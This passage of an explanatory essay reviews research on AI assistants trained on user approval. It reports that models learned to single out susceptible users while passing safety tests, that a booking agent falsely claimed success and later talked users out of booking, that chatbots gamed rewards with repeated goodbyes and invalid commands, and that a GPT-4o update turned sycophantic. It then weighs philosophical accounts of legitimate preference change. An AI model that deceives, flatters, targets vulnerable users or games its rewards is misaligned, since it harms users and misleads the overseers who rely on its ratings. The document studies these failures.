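The researchers then made most of the simulated users reward sound advice and a minority reward encouragement. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It used short descriptions of each user to tell the two groups apart, and the result held when the descriptions did not say the susceptible users were gullible.

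A developer could easily miss this, because a model that mistreated every user in the susceptible 2% and nobody else would look fine in 98% of its conversations. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target those users.

The experiment gives much less evidence about whether models learn to change what users want. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the researchers decided in advance how each kind of user would rate the answers. In the closest case, the model learned to make users who were unsure about doing something risky more likely to do it, because a good short-term experience raised their later ratings. This changed a decision within a conversation, but the researchers did not test whether preferences changed lastingly. They also tried training over up to ten steps, but it was too unstable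 to produce more harmful behaviour than the shorter conversations did.

No real people took part, but the 2% result means that only a few real users would need to give ratings like these for the problem to arise. Williams and colleagues also cite another group's user study, in which models trained with RLHF misled human evaluators on factual and coding questions. Evaluators who can't check an answer can be misled this way even if they aren't especially vulnerable.

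### Safety training, filtering and larger models

Williams and colleagues tried two main safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped more, but not in every setting. In the booking conversations, this filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was less likely to catch this because it looks like ordinary advice.

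Reading a model's written reasoning may not help much either. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. Larger models tended to exploit susceptible users less in life-coaching conversations (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when giving general advice (0.81) and answering political questions (0.72).

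The difference seems to depend on how the model learns that someone is susceptible. In the life-coach setting, the instructions described the user as vulnerable and told the model to act as a therapist. In the general advice setting, the main clue was how strongly the user's message sought approval. When the researchers added the therapist role and the descriptions of vulnerability to the advice setting, then removed the differences in writing style, the results came close to those from the life-coach setting. Larger models may be better at both acting on explicit warnings and using subtle clues. Joan's assistant would usually have only subtle clues, such as Joan asking whether she is right to be angry.

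Safety training gave more protection here than in the earlier experiments. In the life-coach setting, two models with about seven billion parameters and no safety training exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while safety-trained models of the same size exploited them little or not at all. The training method may explain the difference between the studies. Williams and colleagues picked the best- and worst-rated examples from 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could have a large effect. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mainly reinforces a model's existing tendencies. Their models were also far smaller than today's leading assistants, so the trend with size may not continue.

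### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has trained a chatbot on reactions from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict when a user would give a reply a heart emoji. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week. They combined the predicted hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot.

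| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% rise meant an increase from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though one person can send many.

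The goodbyes are a clear case of gaming a rating. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still talking. Both trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Among the other changes, the most visible was a warmer, more cheerful tone, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users may have liked this tone from the start, or they may have come to expect it. The experiment measured their reactions, not their tastes, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Meta could have tested this by giving everyone the same version afterwards and checking whether people who had used the warmer ones rated it differently.

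Meta also used live feedback to develop characters for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements because user signals were noisy. They predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to select training examples. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. If developers keep the versions that do best in such tests, they create the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues studied, even if they don't directly reward long-term engagement.

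Feedback can be more reliable when users can see whether the work succeeded. Cursor, which makes programming tools, retrains its coding agent, Composer, on live responses as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

Composer also learned to game its reward. The developers had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided a bad score. Later, it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The developers fixed both problems.

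Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to fool, so each attempt to game the reward effectively becomes a bug report. This is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't, but less plausible for personal advice, because users may not notice when it has misled them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed assistant involved an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

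OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how it used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user ratings can favour agreement and had probably amplified the problem. Because several things changed at once, the episode can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

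The tests before release also relied heavily on approval. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, and the company's automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. Asking more users whether they liked it probably wouldn't have exposed the fault, since being likeable was part of the fault. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when user ratings were good.

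The update was available for only a few days, so the sycophancy did not depend on its having changed users over months.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Feedback collected later could catch many of the failures described above. Joan might give five stars to an assistant that says it has booked her train, but she won't after she arrives at the station without a ticket.

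*RLHS* (2025) tested a way to get some of this benefit without waiting. Before evaluators rate an answer, they see a simulation of what might happen if someone followed the advice. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings produced more useful advice than training on immediate ratings, and satisfaction remained high. The method depends on predicting consequences well, which is easier for a purchase than for a family quarrel, where the outcome depends on what several people do over many months.

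Real long-term ratings don't require predicting outcomes, but they give the assistant time to change the user who gives them. In the thought experiment about unhealthy food, Alice would have given her assistant top marks at the end. Simulated outcomes have an advantage here because the evaluator can judge them without having been influenced by the assistant for months.

Whether people return is an even less reliable measure of long-term satisfaction. Joan might come back every day because the assistant helps her, or because she has stopped calling her friends. Retention is also harder to use in training. Han and colleagues could predict hearts well, but they warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model because they depend on many things besides a particular reply.

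### Evidence that assistants learn to change preferences

There is good evidence that training on human approval can teach models sycophancy. Williams and colleagues produced sycophancy in controlled simulations, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o fits their results. The evidence that a model can learn to single out susceptible users comes from simulations. None of these studies shows that a deployed assistant has learned to change its users' lasting preferences.

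This is only weak evidence that the systems haven't learned to shape users, because the developers measured reactions, engagement and completed work but did not check whether users wanted different things afterwards.

An assistant can change users' preferences as a side effect of being warm and always available, so finding that users had changed would not be enough to show that the system had learned to shape them. In the 28-day trial with ChatGPT, talking about personal matters made people more willing to confide in an AI, but the trial did not test whether training had favoured behaviour that has this effect.

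To test whether assistants learn to influence users, researchers could adapt Krueger and colleagues' method of moving systems between environments. They could train several versions of an assistant on live ratings for a few months, with some versions keeping the same users throughout and others swapping users every day. Users in both groups would have used assistants for equally long, but only the versions that kept their users could gain much by changing them.

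The researchers would then randomly assign new users to the finished versions and measure their preferences several weeks later. They could also look for manipulative behaviour in the conversations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and India that measure both this behaviour and changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. If the versions that had kept the same users changed new users' preferences more, that would be good evidence that training had taught them to change preferences. A null result would be harder to interpret. Switching did not remove the effect in Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, so both groups of versions might have learned to influence users.

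## Whose preferences count when preferences change

If an experiment like this showed that an assistant had learned to change its users' preferences, its developers would still have to decide which changes to prevent. An assistant trained to minimise all drift could not change what pupils enjoy hearing, as a piano teacher does, or help a client stop wanting revenge, as a therapist may. If Joan's assistant were trained this way, it could not persuade her to listen to her brother's side of the quarrel, because she might then want a different outcome from the one she wanted in February.

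Holding people to what they first wanted can harm them too. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. A reward signal based only on what Joan wanted in February would keep rewarding answers that suited her anger, even after she had begun to forgive him.

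Kanwal and Tran point out that a system can satisfy the preferences people express either by respecting their choices or by shaping what they want. Asking users whether they are satisfied therefore doesn't distinguish good influence from bad.

### Eight objectives and a reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could use for a person whose preferences change. One of their test cases adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He writes nothing unless his assistant encourages him. Once he is a poet, he hates it. If the encouragement stops, he gives up poetry and his ambition returns.

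Suppose the assistant's decisions cover ten years. Derek isn't a poet in the first year, and encouragement in any year makes him one in the next. He scores each year spent as a poet at +10 while he is ambitious and at −10 while he is a poet. He scores all other years at 0. The −10 comes from the original example, and the other numbers are illustrative.

In the table, R_θ(t) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step t. The person starts in state θ₀, is in state θₜ at step t, and ends in state θ_H. The state θ* is one the developer has chosen as the standard. Sums run over all steps and are averaged over any random outcomes.

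| Objective | What the assistant maximises | Effect on Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ R_θ₀(t) | Makes him a poet |
| Final reward | Σ R_θ_H(t) | Makes him a poet, then lets him stop at the end |
| Real-time reward | Σ R_θₜ(t) | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | R_θₜ(t) for the current step only | Gives no reason to leave him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × R_θ(t) | Makes him a poet |
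| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R_θₜ(t), provided that θ follows its natural evolution | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | Σ R_θ*(t) | Depends on the choice of θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: every θ must accept the policy | Leaves him alone |

An assistant can gain from changing people even if it is always judged by what they wanted at the start. Initial reward is appealing because it seems to rule this out, but Derek's case is a counterexample. Nine years of poetry score 90 by his original preferences, so the assistant encourages him every year. Doing so changes his preferences and makes him miserable, and he scores those years at −90 as he lives them.

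Final reward is appealing because people often judge things better in hindsight. But an assistant trained this way could encourage Derek for nine years and stop in the tenth. His ambition would return, and he would score the nine unhappy years at 90. A system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist in a single step, and the converted Bob approves of the change. Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF resembles final reward, because raters score an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

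Real-time reward evaluates each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. This protects Derek, since leaving him alone scores 0 instead of −90, but it is the objective that favours converting Bob. Myopic reward is meant to remove that incentive by counting only one step, so that the system can't plan to benefit later from having changed the user. But it also ignores Derek's later unhappiness. His first year scores 0 whatever the assistant does, so the objective gives the assistant no reason to avoid encouraging him. Clickbait and flattery can also increase the reward within a single step.

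The natural shifts reward evaluates each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the assistant, so it allows for ordinary growing up. But Derek would stay ambitious without the assistant, so under this objective the assistant again makes him a poet. Like the recommender penalty based on natural tastes, this objective gives no credit for welcome changes that wouldn't have happened without the system.

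Constrained real-time reward also requires the person's cognitive state to follow its natural evolution. This rule protects both Derek and Bob, but a tutor or therapist could hardly do their job under it. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

With privileged reward, the developer decides which version of the person is right. The developer could use the wishes the person would have "if they knew more and thought faster", which is roughly what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Nobody can interview this improved person, so the developer has to guess what they would want. In Derek's case, the assistant makes him a poet if the developer picks his ambitious self and leaves him alone if the developer picks his unhappy self.

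### Reward lock-in

Optimizing for initial reward can also keep someone in a cognitive state they would otherwise have left, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the best policy under this objective is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he stops wanting to see them, the best policy is to win him back. Collecting new ratings may not help, because they would come from someone the system has kept a believer.

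A therapy chatbot could do the same to a client who at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. It would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

A system can lock in people's preferences by keeping new experiences from them, as well as by repeating old messages. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who likes delivering plates of soup and doesn't care about putting onions in pots. The player enjoys the onion task more with each onion delivered. On a scale from 0 (only plates) to 1 (only onions), the first onion would move the player's preference from 0 to 0.5. A robot that maximises the player's initial preference therefore has an incentive to block the way to the pot, even when another onion would improve the team's score. Similarly, an assistant tied to Joan's early wish for reassurance would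 have an incentive not to suggest the phone call that might end the quarrel.

### Changes that every version of a person accepts

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow good influence without having to define it. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

expected total under R_θ with π ≥ expected total under R_θ with inaction, for every θ the person could reach.

The system must then choose a policy that is Pareto efficient among the unambiguously desirable ones, meaning that no other policy in that group is at least as good for every version of the person and better for at least one.

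In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but both future Taylors agree with the present one that staying undecided is worst. An assistant could therefore encourage either career, even though this would change what Taylor wants.

Such agreement is rare because each version of the person has a veto, including versions that only manipulation could produce. The unhappy Derek vetoes poetry, and the unconverted Bob vetoes conspiracy theories. The more ways a person could change, the more vetoes there are. Only inaction is sure to pass, because the test compares every policy with inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no other policy passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

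Another example suggests that a better formula wouldn't solve the problem. Diana, tired and scrolling on her couch, doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same states, actions and rewards as Bob, so any objective that uses only these must treat the two alike. Anyone who thinks the system should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone must be relying on something else, such as how each change comes about. Diana might also have hired the trainer to overrule her when she is tired. The model can't directly record such a wish, because its reward functions score situations and actions but not changes from one reward function to another.

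### Removing the incentive without preventing the effect

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a method that doesn't require developers to say which preferences are good. They divide the world into a robust part, which the system may use to increase its reward, and a delicate part, which it may not. Something is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate influence on it could easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs are an example.

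The system then scores each action by

the reward expected if it takes the action, but the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action.

In the simplest example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but someone is standing in the way, and the robot could push them into a river. An ordinary system pushes the person in. With the new objective, the robot calculates its reward as though the person were still on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path.

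The objective gives the robot no incentive to use the person's position, but it doesn't protect the person from side effects. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to change it for the worse. They tested the method in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had used. It slowed the drift in readers' interests without making recommendations much less accurate. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers grew fonder of whatever they saw.

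Developers also have to decide which effects are legitimate ways to earn reward. In the recommender, Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as delicate but their loyalty as robust, assuming that a service may win loyal users by being good. Joan's growing preference for confiding in her assistant could count as either. If her developers treat it as loyalty, the assistant can earn more reward by strengthening it. If they treat it as a delicate preference, the assistant loses that incentive, though its warmth and constant availability may strengthen the preference anyway. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this classification is an ethical decision.

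The method is also hard to apply over more than one step, because developers generally can't learn from experiments what the reward would have been if the action had changed everything except the delicate part, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. Even if they held Derek's ambition fixed in the calculation, the assistant would still make him a poet.

### Philosophical accounts of legitimate change

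Philosophers have asked similar questions about changes unrelated to AI. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit distinguishes desires that depend on their own persistence from those that don't. If Joan wants curry for dinner but by evening would rather have soup, her earlier desire no longer counts. But she may want her father never to be left alone whether or not she goes on wanting it, and that desire could still give her some reason to act after she has lost it. This seems too demanding in other cases. Most people would think that a man of sixty who longed for decades to be a poet, but no longer cares, has no reason to start writing poems now.

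In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examines adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing because they can't have what they wanted. His example is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster thinks such preferences are a poor guide to a person's welfare. He contrasts them with preferences people acquire through experience, which should survive when the old options return. Donald Bruckner replied in 2009 that adaptive preferences can be perfectly reasonable. Almost everyone's tastes have adjusted to what was available, and a person who learns to love the life they have may endorse that love on reflection.

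L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices such as whether to have a child. People can't know beforehand what the experience will be like, and it may change what they care about, so Paul argues that they can't choose by comparing how much they would value each outcome. They might instead ask whether they want to discover who they will become. One reply is that people who can't imagine how they will feel can still estimate it from others' experience, for example if most parents say they are glad to have had children. But such reports show only that people approve of the change afterwards, as the converted Bob does.

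L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein applied a similar idea to nudges in 2019, proposing that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as they themselves judge it afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could itself cause people to approve of it, and proposed in 2022 that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of this test.

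Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who set out to acquire a value. A student who finds classical music dull may take a course because they suspect there is something in it worth loving. They can't yet fully appreciate their reason for taking the course, but they can act on a partial understanding that improves as they learn. Callard argues that this gradual process can be rational even if no single decision explains it, although Carroll and colleagues list her with Paul among philosophers who see no rational basis for decisions that change the self. A problem for her account is that a cult recruit might describe their own progress in exactly the same words as the student. Callard also says little about welcome changes that nobody was aiming for, such as growing fond of a neighbour.

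Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) takes a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. Suppose Joan in January scores an evening's talk with a friend at 6 and one with the assistant at 2, while Joan in June scores them at 3 and 5. If the two selves count equally, the friend scores higher, by 4.5 to 3.5. If January gets a fifth of the weight, the assistant scores higher, by 4.4 to 3.6. The answer depends on the weights, and there is no agreed way to set them. The calculation also assumes that a point means the same to Joan in January as in June. If a system gives weight to future selves regardless of how they came about, it may also have an incentive to create selves that are easy to please.

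In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann looks at how a change happens instead of which self approves of it. One example compares a man who learns to love jazz by listening to it for weeks and a woman whose cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make her love it. They end up with the same taste, but the man directed the process and could have stopped at any time. Ammann therefore proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person determines it and can slow, stop or redirect it.

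A third listener discovers jazz because a recommender system keeps serving videos about it. Nobody forced them to watch, but the system may have made it harder to stop, and Ammann finds the case ambiguous. Most assistant users are probably closer to this listener than to the other two. Joan opens the app freely every time, and no particular conversation takes away her control. If self-determination is a matter of degree, gradual cases are the hardest for the account to judge, and most drift is gradual.

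### Judging assistants by their role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what matters to them, but not conclusive evidence. When someone changes their mind because they have learned a fact, a system can aim for what they would want if better informed. But this doesn't help when their values change and neither the old nor the new values are better informed. The paper also rejects averaging across a person's selves over time as a complete answer, because it ignores what makes them one person with one life to lead.

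They propose that developers should instead train a general-purpose assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant wouldn't assume it knew what the user wanted, and it would help with hard choices without making them for the user. It would sometimes put the user's values ahead of an immediate request, let those values develop without manipulating them, and respect other people. They argue that much of RLHF already works somewhat like this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether it satisfies their own desires.

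They also suggest a way to stop a system from steering users towards requests that are easier to satisfy. The system would rank outcomes only within a sequence of requests, and would have no preference between sequences. If Joan asked for candour, it would try to be candid, but it would gain nothing by getting her to ask for praise instead. They say it is still unclear how to build this into large systems.

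The proposal's main weakness is that it brings back the question it was meant to avoid. A good assistant lets values change in acceptable ways, so somebody still has to decide which ways are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should decide this collectively. But if people have used assistants for years, the assistants may have shaped their idea of good assistance too.

### Two users

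These positions lead to different verdicts about Joan, who by June would rather confide in her assistant than in a friend. They differ less about Martin, an invented user who believed the moon landings were fake until an assistant showed him accurate evidence. The table applies each position to both cases. Its verdicts are interpretations that the writers do not state themselves.

| Position | Joan prefers to confide in the assistant | Martin gives up his belief |
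|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Her earlier wish to rely on friends may keep some claim | His wish to expose the hoax lapses, because it depended on there being one |
| Elster | Suspect if she adapted to having nobody to talk to | Acceptable, since he learned something |
| Paul | She couldn't fully judge the change in advance | Little difficulty, unless the belief was central to his life |
| Callard | Not aspiration, because she never set out to value this | Aspiration only if he was trying to become a better judge of evidence |
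| Pettigrew | Depends on the weight given to January | The weights matter only for values that changed along with the belief |
| Ammann | Depends on whether she noticed and could still go back | Legitimate if he could question the evidence and stop |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Acceptable if the assistant respected her values, including any she places on friendship | Acceptable if the assistant was honest and didn't manipulate him |

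The verdict on Joan's case depends on which test a developer uses. If she is content in June but would have been dismayed in January, her change in preferences passes Paul and Sunstein's test, which requires approval afterwards, but fails Pettigrew's, which requires approval both before and after. Sharma and colleagues' standard, that people's judgements and actions should reflect their own values, doesn't resolve this because it doesn't specify whether Joan's own values are those she held in January or in June.

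Elster's contrast suggests an experiment. If Joan came to prefer the assistant because her friends were busy, her preference should weaken when a good listener becomes available, whereas it should last if she found the assistant more helpful than she had expected. The five-minute experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that such preferences can be reversed early on. Reversing them may be harder after six months, because friends she no longer calls may have stopped calling her. On Ammann's account, the change would be less legitimate if Joan could no longer reverse it, even if she had no wish to.

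Martin's case looks easier because a belief can be false, but ParetoUD could still prevent the assistant from correcting him. If a developer treats his belief as part of the cognitive state that scores the assistant, the Martin who believes in the hoax can veto any correction. Carroll and colleagues suggest handling beliefs separately, for example by scoring each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. This removes the veto, but somebody has to decide which beliefs are correct, which is much easier for the moon landings than for a disputed economic policy.

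A true conclusion may not be enough either, since an assistant could have brought Martin to the same one by inventing a document. The change might pass Paul and Sunstein's test if he was glad to have changed his mind, but it would fail Ammann's, because a person who can't check what is changing them isn't directing the change. The difference matters in practice because dialogues like Martin's can also promote conspiracy theories.

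A developer could ask users early on how they would like an assistant to influence them. In January, Joan might ask her assistant to suggest that she call a friend whenever she brings up family trouble. If she tells it to stop in June, real-time reward would favour dropping the suggestion at once, initial reward would favour keeping it, and Pettigrew's average would give some weight to both requests. On Ammann's account, whether the assistant should stop would depend on why she changed her mind. She might have found the suggestion useless, or months of talking to the assistant might have made calling a friend seem like too much effort.
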